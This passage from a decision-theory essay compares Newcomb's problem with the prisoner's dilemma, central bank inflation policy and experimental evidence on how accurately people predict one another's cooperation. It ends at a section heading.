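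Bermúdez has a better case when the prizes are closer in size. If the small prize is 90% as valuable as the large one, evidential decision theory recommends cooperating only when the players are more than 95% likely to match. So the two theories disagree about exchanges of nearly equal favors only when exploitation is very unlikely.

Bermúdez later added a second objection. He argues that Newcomb's problem is a *parametric* choice, in which only the agent's act varies and her surroundings settle everything else. The prisoner's dilemma is a *strategic* choice, because each player's rational choice depends on what the other chooses, and each is reasoning about the other. He denies that the predictor is a player, because it effectively knows what the agent will do, its move follows directly from hers, and it has no preferences among the outcomes.

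Badici disputes all three points, arguing that being reliable is not the same as knowing, that the agent's choice does not cause the predictor's move, and that the predictor presumably prefers being right to being wrong. Walker also denies that the distinction between strategic and parametric choices undermines Lewis's view. Neal calls the disagreement "merely a terminological dispute", because it does not settle which choice to make.

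The strategic side of the dilemma matters less than Bermúdez suggests, because defecting is better whatever the partner does. A prisoner who accepts the dominance argument needs to know only her own payoffs, not what her partner is thinking. An evidential decision theorist does have to consider her partner's reasoning. She is told how accurate the predictor is in Newcomb's problem, but in the dilemma she has to estimate the evidential gap from what she knows about her partner and about how people choose. If she knows that her partner always follows the dominance argument, the gap is zero however similar the two are in other ways.

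### When a player knows her own inclination

An estimate of this kind also has to include what the player knows about herself. Suppose two partners share an upbringing that made them either both loyal or both greedy, with equal probability. Loyal people cooperate 90% of the time and greedy people 10% of the time, and given their upbringing, the partners' choices are independent. A player who knows nothing about her own character should think her partner is 82% likely to cooperate if she does and 18% likely if she does not, an evidential gap of 0.64.

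Now suppose that she notices how much she wants to defect and realizes that she is greedy. Her partner is then greedy too, and has a 10% chance of cooperating whatever she decides. Because she has already learned this from her inclination, her act gives her no further evidence about her partner. The evidential gap disappears, even though the two partners are exactly as alike as before.

Philosophers call this the tickle defense, after the "tickle" of desire an agent notices in herself. Evidential decision theorists use it to explain why they would smoke if smoking were harmless but shared a common cause with a disease. If the cause works by making people want to smoke, the desire is already evidence of the disease, and smoking adds no further evidence.

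Arif Ahmed thinks this argument can fail for a prisoner's dilemma. The partners may share a way of deliberating as well as a set of desires, and the outcome of that deliberation may depend partly on chance. A player can know what she wants, and even which way she is leaning, without knowing what she will conclude. She learns that only by deciding, so she can still learn something new about her partner from her decision. Neal agrees, but notes that Ahmed denies that a common cause could work through people's decision rules in the smoking case. Neal thinks it could in both cases. Ellery Eells had argued that rational people would all use the same rule, but Neal replies that decades of argument about Newcomb's problem show that careful people use different ones.

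Ahmed's reply works only if the player has something left to learn. Someone who has thought for an hour and is almost sure what she will do may learn very little from doing it. Very little is enough with Lewis's prizes, but when the benefit is only twice the cost, the gap must still be more than one half after she accounts for all her private knowledge.

### Neal's two embezzlers

In Neal's own example, Alice and Sue have hacked their employer's payment system. Each can authorize one payment before leaving the country. Since they could not pay themselves, each has authorized a payment of $1,000,000 to the other. On the last morning, they learn that employees may now pay themselves up to $1,000. Each must decide, without speaking to the other, whether to cancel her partner's million and take $1,000 instead. They care only about their own money and will never meet again.

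Neal agrees with Lewis that causal and evidential decision theory can conflict in the prisoner's dilemma. But he thinks the standard Newcomb problem, which involves a prediction about a particular person, is the wrong comparison. Sue may be a fairly good replica of Alice, but she is an equally good replica of Mary or any other embezzler of the same type. Her choice works like a single prediction about a whole population. The dilemma is therefore closer to Neal's "impersonal" problem, in which everyone in Toronto finds the million or nobody does, depending on what most Torontonians would choose.

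In the impersonal problem, Alice's choice is evidence about Sue's only because Alice is unsure how people like the two of them behave. If she cooperates, she should raise her estimate of how many such people cooperate, and therefore of how likely Sue is to cooperate. If she already knew that 40% of them cooperate and that they choose independently, her own choice would not change her estimate for Sue, no matter what genes or schooling the two shared.

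Neal calculates how much Alice can know before the conflict between the theories disappears. Suppose that what she knows is equivalent to having watched n embezzlers face this choice, half of whom cooperated. Her own choice then counts as one more observation, and by Neal's formula the evidential gap is

1/(n + 1)

If the large prize is k times the small one, the theories disagree only when the gap exceeds 1/k, so n must be less than k − 1. With Lewis's prizes, they disagree until Alice has seen the equivalent of 999 cases. If the large prize is ten times the small one, they agree once she has seen nine, and if it is only twice as large, they agree after one. People have usually seen far more than nine others decide whether to return a favor, so this kind of evidence will seldom make much difference in ordinary exchanges.

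Neal thinks that Alice should defect even when the evidential gap is large enough. If embezzlers from one population met at random, cooperators would end up $1,000 poorer on average than defectors, so the "why aren't you rich?" objection would not apply to defectors. Cooperators could come out ahead if there were several groups and people met only members of their own, but then, as with Neal's statistical predictor, they would be richer because of their group, not their choice. Neal suspects that the remaining discomfort about defecting is moral, and comes from disliking the assumption that neither woman cares at all about the other.

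His comparison fits strangers better than twins. A twin is a much better replica of Alice than of Mary, so a twin's choice is closer to an individual prediction. A causal decision theorist would defect in either case. Neal's exception for conscious simulations does not apply to the twins, because a simulation plays to win money for the real person, while each copy in a prisoner's dilemma collects its own winnings. Even if Alice did not know which copy she was, taking the $1,000 would add to her own winnings and cost only the other copy $1,000,000.

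### What the correlation must be like

For a prisoner's dilemma with Lewis's pattern of payoffs to divide the two theories as Newcomb's problem does, the condition is

P(partner cooperates | she cooperates, K) − P(partner cooperates | she defects, K) > r

where K is everything the player knows when she decides, including her own leanings. Her partner must not be able to detect and respond to her choice, or the correlation would be partly causal. The two must also share something that affects both choices and that she cannot fully discover except by making her own. Copies of a computer program can easily meet this condition. Two people might meet it if they had learned to reason from the same teacher and had never faced such a choice before, provided that each had much more to gain from the other's cooperation than to lose by cooperating. Two experienced traders who know their own minds and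 the habits of their market would not, even if they nearly always acted alike.

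## Whether central banks face a Newcomb problem

Firms and workers agree on wages partly according to the inflation they expect, and lenders set interest rates in the same way. When a central bank decides how much inflation to allow, they have already acted on a forecast of its decision. The bank's payoffs can fit Lewis's pattern exactly, but it faces Newcomb's problem only if the forecast also depends on its choice in the right way.

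### Why the best policy stops being best

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government can do badly by choosing the best act at every moment, even if everyone shares its aims and it knows exactly what its acts will do. What people do today depends partly on what they expect the government to do tomorrow. The best plan takes this into account, but by tomorrow people have already made their decisions, so a government that picks the best act from then on has no reason to stick to the plan. Economists call this *time inconsistency*.

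In one of their examples, it would be best if nobody built houses on a certain flood plain. If people knew that the government would never protect such houses, they would build elsewhere. But once the houses are there, dams and levees are worth the cost. People can foresee this, so they build there, and the army's engineers then build the levees. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, it is best for society if everyone can use it, but a government that canceled patents for this reason would discourage inventors.

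The problem can arise even when the government considers the whole future each time it chooses. Kydland and Prescott attribute it to the lack of any mechanism that would make later policymakers consider how their acts affect *earlier* decisions through people's expectations. Greene's and McClennen's theories would put such a mechanism in the policymaker's own reasoning.

### The bank's two boxes

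In *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, Barro and Gordon (1983) consider a central bank that gains when inflation is higher than people expected. This surprise inflation lowers unemployment for a while and reduces the real value of the government's debts. The US government owed about $1 trillion in 1981, so each percentage point of surprise inflation was worth about $10 billion to it. Inflation also does harm, and each additional percentage point does more harm than the last.

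Let π be inflation and e the inflation people expected, both in percentage points. With simple numbers for the benefits and costs, the bank's payoff is

2(π − e) − ½π²

For any fixed e, an extra point of inflation adds 2 to the first term, while the second term falls slowly at first and then faster. The payoff is greatest when π is 2. Higher expectations make the bank worse off but do not change which rate is best. If we consider only inflation of 0 and 2, the payoffs are:

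| | People expect 0 | People expect 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hold inflation at 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Allow inflation of 2 | 2 | −2 |

Inflating earns the bank 2 more in either column, just as two-boxing earns $1,000 more whether or not the million is there. But people can work this out. Economists usually assume that people have *rational expectations*, which the Minneapolis Fed explains as using all available information and not repeating past mistakes. People therefore expect inflation of 2, the bank delivers it, and the payoff is −2. A bank that could credibly commit to zero inflation would get 0. A bank would get +2 if people believed its promise of zero inflation and it then inflated, but it cannot regularly fool people who understand its incentives.

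In Lewis's terms, low expectations are the large prize, worth 4, and the gain from inflating is the small prize, worth 2. Because the small prize is half the large one, a bank that followed evidential decision theory would hold inflation at zero only if it thought the public's forecast was more than 75% likely to match its choice.

The economists Frydman, O'Driscoll and Schotter compared government policy with Newcomb's problem in 1982. Broome's *An economic Newcomb problem* (1989) calls the theory of rational expectations a "perfect example" of a practical Newcomb problem. In his version, the government decides whether to expand the money supply. The best outcome is an unexpected expansion, which creates jobs. The second best is no expansion when people expected none. The third is an expected expansion, which only raises prices, and the worst is a recession, which happens when people expect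 an expansion that never comes. An agent facing Nozick's boxes ranks the four possible sums of money in the same order.

The public, as predictor, has more at stake than the being in Nozick's version of the problem. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that time inconsistency can arise even when households are identical and the government wants only what is best for them. All households would gain if all could be fooled, but each has reason to forecast correctly. The public's stake does not undermine the comparison with Newcomb's problem, because Lewis's argument does not depend on what the predictor wants.

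### Forecasts that are right on average

Broome's claim depends on how one understands rational expectations. Suppose that half of all central banks hold inflation at 0 and half allow 2, and that nobody can tell them apart. People rationally expect inflation of 1 from every bank, and they are right on average. A bank that holds inflation at 0 gets a payoff of −2, and one that allows 2 gets 0. A bank cannot infer from its own choice what people expected, so evidential decision theory also recommends inflating.

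If people can tell the banks apart perfectly, the bank that holds inflation at zero gets 0 and the one that inflates gets −2. More generally, let k be the share of the variation in banks' policies that people foresee. Rational forecasts are then 2k points higher, on average, for banks that inflate than for banks that don't. The higher expectations lower an inflating bank's payoff by 4k, while inflating raises it by 2. Banks that hold inflation at zero therefore do better on average only if k is more than one half. So rational expectations alone don't give the bank a Newcomb problem that divides the two theories. People must also be able to foresee much of what distinguishes one bank from another.

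Central banks also tend to know what people expect, because they consult surveys, professional forecasts and market prices before they act. Their problem is therefore an open one, and evidential and causal decision theory both recommend inflating. The condition on k then determines which *kind* of bank does better on average, just as the threshold in the desert case determined which kind of driver does better.

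### Time inconsistency and its cures

One can accept that the payoffs match and conclude that Newcomb's problem is merely a case of time inconsistency. On this reading, people disagree about the boxes because some are thinking of the moment before the prediction and others of the moment after, and ordinary decision theory has an answer for each. A central bank's practical task is then to find institutions that will hold it to the policy it would have chosen in advance.

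A legislature could set a rule for the bank that is hard to change. A government could also appoint a governor who dislikes inflation more than the public does. If she counts the cost of inflation four times as heavily as in the formula above, the rate she prefers is 0.5. People will expect this rate, and the payoff by the original formula is about −0.13 instead of −2. She is a straightforward maximizer, and people can trust her because of what she wants. MacIntosh suggested that agents solve the problem by changing their own preferences in this way, but a government can hire someone who already has suitable preferences.

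This reading explains why causal decision theorists can support strict rules for central banks, but not what a bank that isn't bound by a rule should do once people have formed their expectations. Many banks are in that position. Kocherlakota (2018) observes in *Practical Policy Evaluation* that economists mostly compare rules, although few policymakers can choose between them.

Barro and Gordon suggest that reputation could take the place of a binding rule. In their model, a bank that surprises people faces one period of distrust, in which they expect inflation of 2. Breaking a promise of zero inflation gains the bank 2 now and costs it 2 in the next period. Any bank that cares even slightly less about the next period will break that promise. It can keep a less ambitious one, however. If δ is the weight it gives to the next period, the lowest rate it can credibly promise is

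2(1 − δ)/(1 + δ)

This is about 0.11 when δ is 0.9. If people withdrew their trust forever, zero inflation would be credible whenever δ was at least one half. The result depends on how people respond to a broken promise, which rational expectations do not determine. *Expectations, Credibility, and Time-Consistent Monetary Policy* (Ireland, 1998) traces the model's many equilibria to the assumption of rational expectations and proposes other restrictions that let a bank build credibility.

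### Playing central banker in the laboratory

The economist Bennett McCallum wrote in 1995 that central bankers who want to follow the best policy "just need to do it", which is also McClennen's advice to the resolute chooser. Duffy and Heinemann (2018), in *Central Bank Reputation, Cheap Talk and Transparency as Substitutes for Commitment*, tested whether people playing the role of central banker would follow the best policy. They recruited 480 students in Berlin and Pittsburgh and put them in groups of one central banker and four forecasters. The instructions described unemployment and inflation as the water in two containers, so that opinions about the economy would not influence anyone's choices.

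In the basic version, the forecasters guessed how much water would end up in the inflation container and earned more for more accurate guesses. The banker saw their average guess and then moved between 0 and 80 units of water into that container. Moving 20 units was the best policy on average, but a banker who played only once against forecasters who understood the game would move 60. Each round had a five-in-six chance of being followed by another. Duffy and Heinemann calculated that this was enough for reputation to sustain the best policy.

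Each group played one of six versions. The last column gives the bankers' earnings as a share of what the best policy would have earned:

| Version | What was different | Share of best earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The banker moved first and the forecasters saw the move | 89.8% |
| Discretion | The basic version | 63.9% |
| Cheap talk | The banker first announced a plan but was free to depart from it | 82.1% |
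| Policy transparency | The forecasters learned afterward how much the banker had moved | 65.2% |
| Cheap talk and policy transparency | Both of these changes | 66.0% |
| Economic transparency | The forecasters learned about shocks to unemployment before guessing | 66.8% |

Bankers who could commit moved about 20 units on average, and the others significantly more. In three of the five versions without commitment, Duffy and Heinemann could not distinguish the average from 60. Unemployment also varied more under discretion than under commitment, even though discretion let bankers respond to shocks, which should have helped them steady it.

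Announcements seem to have helped mostly by misleading people. In the cheap talk version, forecasters underestimated inflation by about 13 units in the first 15 rounds, which lowered unemployment and raised the bankers' earnings to 90.9% of the best possible. The bankers were at first getting the payoff for a successful surprise (+2 in the earlier table), but forecasters became less trusting with experience, and the bankers' earnings fell to 72.8% in the last 15 rounds. In the published version, Duffy and Heinemann (2021) also tried committees of three bankers. The committees produced less inflation than predicted for a single round, but did no better than bankers who could commit.

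Jasmina Arifovic and Thomas Sargent found more restraint in a similar experiment in 2003. In about three quarters of their sessions, the players reached the best policy and kept to it for a while, though some later moved away from it. Their bankers acted without seeing the forecasts, as in a closed Newcomb problem. Duffy and Heinemann think this may explain the difference, because a banker who doesn't know what people expect cannot deliberately surprise them. An evidential decision theorist would also have more reason for restraint in the closed version. But the experiments differed in other ways, including how much the players knew about the model, so they do not show that anyone reasoned evidentially.

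### What the public's forecast rests on

If people predict a central bank's behavior from its *incentives*, as in Barro and Gordon's account of discretion, they will expect inflation of 2 from any bank with those payoffs. A bank that would hold inflation at zero will therefore get −4. Hume's farmer was in the same position, because his neighbor judged him by what men are generally like. Such a forecast can be right about every bank that inflates and still give no bank a reason to stop inflating.

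Forecasts based on the bank's *record* do give it a reason, but it is a reason even under causal decision theory, because today's policy affects tomorrow's expectations. Brazil's central bank began raising interest rates in March 2021, more than a year before the United States and the euro area. Using a model fitted to Brazilian data, Bocola, Dovis and colleagues (2025) conclude that this swift action improved the bank's reputation and later let it control inflation with a smaller loss of output. The public must also be able to see the record. Stokey compares a bank that fixes its exchange rate, which everyone can see, with one that controls the growth of money, which people must infer from inflation, so that the bank may lose its reputation through bad luck.

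Duffy and Heinemann's forecasters relied on both past inflation and the banker's announcements. Under discretion, each extra unit of inflation in one round raised their next guesses by about 0.29 units, other things being equal. With cheap talk, each extra unit in the banker's announcement raised their guesses by about 0.42 units, but this fell to 0.18 when forecasters could check afterward what the banker had done.

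A bank's problem is closest to Newcomb's if people can predict its way of deciding. Kydland and Prescott note that a change of administration can alter expectations before the new officials have done anything. This might happen because people can tell how the new officials will reason when surprise inflation becomes tempting. In that case, under functional decision theory, the officials should hold inflation at zero even after people have formed their expectations. But people may instead have learned that the new officials dislike inflation more than their predecessors did, and causal decision theory can explain why such officials would allow less of it.

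Separating these explanations would require comparing governors who have the same preferences, powers and record but differ in whether they would give in to the temptation. With the payoffs above, those who resisted would do better on average only if the public could foresee more than half of the variation between governors. Duffy and Heinemann's experiment could not test for this kind of foresight, because the forecasters never knew who their banker was, and the computer drew new groups and a new banker at the start of each game.

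## How well people predict one another's cooperation

Nozick's problem assumes a predictor who is nearly always right. Lenders, neighbors and passing drivers have only their own judgment, so the comparison between promises and Newcomb's problem depends on how accurate that judgment is. Since the 1970s, psychologists and economists have measured it by letting people meet, having them play a single prisoner's dilemma, and asking each player to guess what the other would do. In most of these experiments, players who plan to defect have good reason to look like cooperators, as does a driver stranded in the desert who promises a reward he doesn't intend to pay.

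### Guesses after a conversation

In 1993, the economist Robert Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan had 99 students who had not met before talk in groups of three for half an hour. The students knew that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two, for payoffs of $3, $2, $1 and $0. They could make promises, but nobody would enforce them. The students cooperated about 74% of the time, and their predictions of their partners' choices were right about 76% of the time. Of the partners they expected to cooperate, 81% did, and of those they expected to defect, 57% defected.

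Jeannette Brosig obtained a similar result in 2002 with 143 participants who met in pairs for ten minutes at a time. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three more studies, with 60, 84 and 158 students, and combined the results with those of the three earlier studies they knew of. They measured accuracy by an *odds ratio*, the odds that a player predicts cooperation from a partner who cooperates, divided by the odds that she predicts it from one who defects. Random guessing would give a ratio of 1. The combined ratio was 2.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57.

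The results of the six studies differed by more than chance would explain. In the first new study, the ratio was 0.90, no better than guessing. In the third new study it was 4.00, but the players in that study would find out what their partners had done, so they had more reason to think about their reputations. Like earlier researchers, Sparks and colleagues left out players who announced that they would defect. Everyone believed those players, so including them would have raised the estimates.

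### Better than what?

Whether 76% is impressive depends on the comparison. Frank and his coauthors compared their students with someone who predicts cooperation just as often, but at random. If a share q of players cooperate and the guesser predicts cooperation with probability p, she is right with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Frank's students predicted cooperation about 81% of the time. Random guesses made at that rate would have been right about 65% of the time, and the students beat that by 11 percentage points. Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2012) argue in *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?* that this benchmark is too low, because always predicting cooperation would have been right 74% of the time. By that standard, they say, neither Frank's students nor Brosig's did better than chance.

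They are right about raw accuracy. But a stranger who trusts every driver can also have a high success rate, like the predictor who forecasts two-boxing for everyone, and this gives honest drivers no advantage. An honest driver benefits from getting a favorable prediction *more often* than a dishonest one. The percentages above imply that Frank's students predicted cooperation for about 89% of the cooperators and 60% of the defectors, a gap of 29 percentage points, although this hardly raised the number of correct guesses.

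Converting the combined odds ratio to an accuracy allows comparison with the thresholds for Newcomb's problem. If a guesser is equally accurate about cooperators and defectors, the odds ratio is (a/(1 − a))², where a is her accuracy. A ratio of 2.19 then corresponds to an accuracy of about 60%, with a confidence interval from 54% to 65%.

### Strangers on a game show

Belot and colleagues tested outside observers using a Dutch television show, where the players had more money at stake. In the final round, two contestants talked and then each chose whether to share or grab a prize with a median value of €1,683. If both shared, they split the prize. If only one grabbed, that contestant took it all, and if both grabbed, neither got anything. The study used 69 episodes and 169 viewers, mostly students, who typically watched four or six episodes each. The viewers estimated how likely each contestant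 was to share, and earned more for better estimates.

Contestants shared 43% of the time. On average, viewers' estimates of the probability of sharing were 7 points higher for contestants who shared than for those who grabbed. When the researchers counted any estimate above 50% as a prediction of sharing, viewers were right 52% of the time, less often than if they had always predicted grabbing.

The viewers raised their estimates by only about 5 points after a contestant volunteered a promise to share, although 73% of the contestants who did so kept their promise. Those who promised nothing shared 28% of the time, and those who promised only because the host asked shared 26% of the time. A viewer who predicted sharing after a voluntary promise and grabbing otherwise would have been right about roughly 56% of the sharers and 85% of the grabbers, which averages 70%. This rule is fitted to these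 contestants, so it would probably do less well with new ones, and it would stop working if grabbers learned to volunteer promises.

Viewers seemed better at judging contestants whom the host had pressed. Their estimates of the chance of sharing rose by 10 points for those who promised and then shared, and fell by 4 for those who promised and then grabbed. But only about five contestants kept a promise made under this pressure, so the difference could easily be due to those particular people.

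People can also be badly wrong about how common cooperation is. The viewers estimated 52% on average, which was 9 points too high. In *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions* (2024), raters spent one to eight seconds on each of 94 players, depending on whether they saw a label, a photograph, a video or nothing. They expected 58.7% to cooperate in the first round, but 74.5% did.

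### Judging others by oneself

Someone who can't read a stranger may assume the stranger will do what she would do. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that players in these experiments tend to guess that others will choose as they themselves intend to. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) had 105 students chat in groups of three for ten minutes and told them about the game only afterward. The students cooperated 66% of the time. They guessed correctly how others had treated them in 109 of 206 cases, compared with 108 expected from random guessing at the same rates. In 87% of cases, a student guessed that the other person had made the same choice she had. Students may have been projecting, or they may have been justifying their own choices, which they made before guessing.

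If talking leads people to make the same choice, players can predict their partners well just by assuming that they will do as the players themselves do. Suppose that after a conversation both players cooperate in 60% of pairs, both defect in 15%, and the remaining 25% split. Players who make this assumption will be right 75% of the time, with an odds ratio of 5.8, without any insight into their partners' characters. This could account for some of the success in experiments where players negotiated before choosing. It could not have helped the game-show viewers, who were not playing, and the contestants' choices were uncorrelated anyway. The show is the cleaner test in this respect, and its viewers did worse than most of the conversation partners.

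In *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015) tried to separate the ways talking affects cooperation, using a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with 334 people in Amsterdam. Players who chose before meeting cooperated 21% of the time, and meeting silently for ten seconds before choosing made little difference. Two minutes of talk without promises raised the rate to 43%, and two minutes of unrestricted talk raised it to 77%. The researchers attribute about 74% of the total increase to players judging whom they could trust, and the rest to promises committing the people who made them.

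"Judging whom to trust" here includes hearing a promise and believing it. A separate test had classified the players as selfish or social. Selfish players cooperated much less than social ones when they chose before meeting, but the difference shrank or disappeared in the other versions. So if players could tell who was going to cooperate, they were doing more than detecting a fixed type. They may have been predicting a choice that the conversation had helped to bring about, whereas Nozick's being does not influence the choice it predicts.

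Projection can also benefit cooperators directly. In *A "Cognitive Miser" Theory of Cooperators Advantage*, Orbell and Dawes (1991) consider people who are free not to play. If people assume that others resemble them, cooperators expect to meet cooperators and often offer to play, while defectors expect to meet defectors and more often stay out. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 2 points to each player, defecting alone 3, mutual defection −1, cooperating alone −2 and staying out 0. Half the population are cooperators, who offer to play 90% of the time, and half are defectors, who offer 30% of the time. A game takes place only if both offer. Cooperators then average 0.54 points per meeting and defectors 0.36. If everyone had to play, cooperators would average 0 and defectors 1.

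Orbell and Dawes (1993), in *Social Welfare, Cooperators' Advantage, and the Option of Not Playing the Game*, found in the laboratory that when people could choose not to play, intending cooperators did relatively better and the players as a whole earned more. Cooperators gained because they were more willing to play, not because they could recognize and avoid defectors.

Cooperators can therefore prosper without anyone predicting anything about them, so their success in such a setting is not evidence of a Newcomb problem. Their advantage comes from how often they offer to play rather than from cooperating itself. In the example above, a defector who offered to play as often as the cooperators do would average 1.08 points.

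Letting people choose their partners may even favor defectors. In *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Myagkov and Orbell had students play in groups of 14, in full view of each other, and let them choose partners after five games with random ones. The students preferred people who had never cooperated, although the researchers had expected the choices to be no better than random. When students picked in turn, those who had never cooperated had a 56% chance of being among the early picks in one set of experiments and 62% in another. They also attracted higher bids at auction. Only about a quarter of the students had cooperated at all in the first five games, so the results for committed cooperators come from few people.

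Knowing someone for longer seems to help people predict their cooperation, though not in every study. Vernarelli (2016), in *Predicting Altruistic Behavior and Assessing Homophily*, gave 30 members of a college sorority $10 each to divide with an anonymous student outside it. They predicted each other's generosity better than chance, and their accuracy depended on how close they were. But generous members did not tend to have generous friends, and being recognized as generous benefits people only if others then treat them differently. Vernarelli also describes a 2014 study by Simpson and colleagues in which subjects relied heavily on their own behavior when predicting their friends' and did no better than chance.

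### Conscience and its mimics

Frank had a theoretical reason to expect people to judge one another's honesty imperfectly. In 1987 he asked whether a self-interested person would choose to have a conscience if she could. A conscience makes cheating unpleasant, so she would pass up some gains. But if it also shows, in a blush or a manner that is hard to fake, other honest people will want to deal with her. Whether this makes up for the lost gains depends on how easily they can recognize that she has a conscience.

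The usual prisoner's dilemma points illustrate his argument. Suppose a cooperator can give up 0.3 points to examine possible partners and be sure of finding another cooperator. She then gets 3 − 0.3 = 2.7 points. If she instead takes whoever comes along, she gets 3 from a cooperator and nothing from a defector, or 3h on average, where h is the share of cooperators in the population.

1. If h is below 0.9, checking is worth the cost. Cooperators find each other and get 2.7, while defectors have only each other to play with and get 1. Conscience spreads.
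2. If h is above 0.9, checking costs more than it saves. Cooperators stop doing it, defectors get 5 from every cooperator they meet, and conscience declines.

The population therefore settles at nine honest people for every mimic, someone who lacks a conscience but passes for a person who has one. In general, the share of mimics is

c/(R − S)

where c is the cost of checking, R the reward for mutual cooperation and S the payoff for cooperating alone. The more a person stands to lose to a cheat, the rarer cheats will be. Myagkov and Orbell report a related claim from Frank's 1988 book, that evolution will invest more in scrutiny where cheats do more damage. They add that the same reasoning applies to the gains from cheating, which might make people better at deceiving than at detecting.

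Frank argues that people who live among mostly honest neighbors will not scrutinize one another very closely. Accuracy of about 60% among students who mostly cooperate is therefore consistent with his theory, but the view that people are simply poor judges predicts similar results in these experiments. Raising the stakes for the judges would help to distinguish the two explanations, because Frank would expect people with more to lose to look harder and judge better.

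Manson and colleagues argue that if signs of conscience are merely hard for defectors to fake, any mutation that made them easy to fake would spread. A continuing arms race between deceivers and skeptical judges might still leave plenty of cooperation and only occasional exploitation. The researchers' data hint at successful mimicry. Once the researchers allowed for the guesser's own choice, students expected more cooperation from people who scored higher on a test for psychopathic traits. Four mannerisms that an earlier study had linked to selfish play (crossing the arms, leaning back, and touching the hands or face) did not predict who would defect.

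### How visible preferences have to be

Economists have studied the evolution of trustworthiness more generally using models in which people act on their preferences, but preferences spread according to the material payoffs they produce. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari took this approach in 1992. In 2007, Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya proved that if people can see each other's preferences, only an efficient outcome can be stable, which in the usual prisoner's dilemma means mutual cooperation. If they can't, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, so everyone defects. Even a very small chance of seeing another person's preferences can make universal defection unstable.

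Hume's farmers can illustrate the cases between these extremes. Suppose that with probability v a farmer's neighbor can see whether the farmer would return a favor. Otherwise the neighbor knows only what share of farmers are honest, and he helps if that share is more than one third.

If fewer than a third of farmers are honest, he helps only those he can see are honest. Honest farmers average 1 + 2v points and dishonest ones get 1, so honesty spreads whenever v is above zero. If more than a third are honest, he helps everyone except those he can see are dishonest. Honest farmers then get 3 points and dishonest ones average 5 − 4v, so honesty keeps spreading only if v is above one half. If v is below one half, the population settles at one honest farmer in three. This threshold for v is again the cost of returning a favor divided by the benefit of receiving one.

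This result depends on the neighbor always being right when he has an impression of the farmer, even though he sometimes has none. Suppose instead that he always forms an impression, and that it is right 60% of the time, as in the combined experiments. If fewer than a quarter of farmers are honest, even one who makes a good impression is too likely to cheat, so the neighbor helps nobody and honesty gains a farmer nothing. If between a quarter and about 43% are honest, he helps only those who make a good impression, and honest farmers average 2.2 points while dishonest ones average 2.6. If the share is higher still, he helps everyone, and dishonest farmers get 2 points more than honest ones. The share of honest farmers therefore falls whenever it is high enough for the neighbor to help anyone.

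### Helping without asking the price

How a person decides can also be a sign of whether others can trust her. A friend who asks how much work a favor will take before agreeing to it shows that she might refuse if it were too much. In *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (2016), Jillian Jordan and colleagues tested whether people use this sign. Subjects could help someone at a cost to themselves, and another person then decided how much money to entrust to them. In one experiment, subjects could agree to help without looking up the exact cost. In the other, the researchers timed their decisions.

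Subjects were more likely to help without calculating when the other person could see how they had decided. People who helped this way won more trust and proved more trustworthy with the money than people who had calculated first.

Agreeing without looking is risky, which may be why it is informative. Suppose that doing a favor means losing 1 point nine times in ten and 20 points the tenth time. Someone who looks first and refuses the 20-point favors loses 0.9 points on average, while someone who agrees blindly loses 2.9. Losing the extra 2 points is worthwhile only for a person who cares about helping or expects to gain at least that much from being trusted. But the subjects calculated less when others were watching, so some of them were probably aware of the impression they were making. A causal decision theorist could also agree without looking in order to be trusted, because she decides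 not to look before the other person decides whether to trust her.

### Accuracy and stakes

As before, let a be the chance that others trust an honest person and c the chance that they trust a dishonest one. For the hitchhiker, honesty pays on average if its cost is a smaller share of the benefit than 1 − c/a. For the closed boxes, the corresponding limit is a − c. The measured accuracies give these limits:

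| Basis of the prediction | Average accuracy | Highest cost for the hitchhiker | Highest cost for the closed boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank's students | 65% | 33% | 29% |
| Six studies combined | 60% | 32% | 19% |
| Low end of the combined interval | 54% | 14% | 7% |
| High end of the combined interval | 65% | 47% | 31% |
| Game-show viewers | 54% | 13% | 7% |
| Voluntary promises on the show | 70% | 73% | 41% |

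For the viewers' row, the assumption is that viewers would trust each contestant with the probability they stated. For the three rows on the combined studies, it is that predictions were equally accurate for cooperators and defectors.

In the desert, where the cost is 0.1% of the benefit, every row in the table is well above what is needed. In an exchange of favors with the usual points, the cost is 50% of the benefit. Ordinary judgment falls short of this, even at the high end of the interval, and only the rule about voluntary promises exceeds it, in the hitchhiker's case. Frank's students played for stakes with the same 50% ratio, so their skill at reading each other would not have made honesty profitable in a one-sided exchange on those terms. Gauthier's constrained maximizers need more than two-thirds accuracy at those payoffs, even when everyone else is a constrained maximizer, so 60%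 would not be enough for them either.

These limits concern the cost relative to the benefit. Larger sums may also attract more practiced liars or make judges more careful. The game-show viewers were less accurate than Frank's students, and the contestants were playing for far more money. But the viewers were also watching a recording instead of taking part in a conversation, so it is hard to know which difference mattered.

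What the predictor stands to gain or lose also matters, because a prediction affects the driver only if the stranger acts on it. Suppose the stranger can judge drivers as well as Frank's students judged each other, and the same share of drivers are honest. Drivers who look honest then pay 81% of the time, and those who look dishonest pay 43%. If the reward is $1,000 and the trip costs the stranger $300 in time and fuel, he should pick up both kinds. If it costs him $900, he should leave both in the desert. His judgment changes his decision only when the trip costs between $430 and $810. Hume's neighbor, who should help anyone with more than a one-in-three chance of returning the favor, would help all of Frank's students, including those he correctly predicted would cheat.

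## Whether people choose as if a prediction depended on their choice

Psychologists have also run experiments in which they tell people that someone or something has already predicted their choice. Many people then give up a sure payment, as though leaving it could put money in a box that is already full or empty. How many do so depends heavily on how the experimenter presents the problem, and their reasons are harder to establish than their choices.

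### Newcomb's problem outside philosophy

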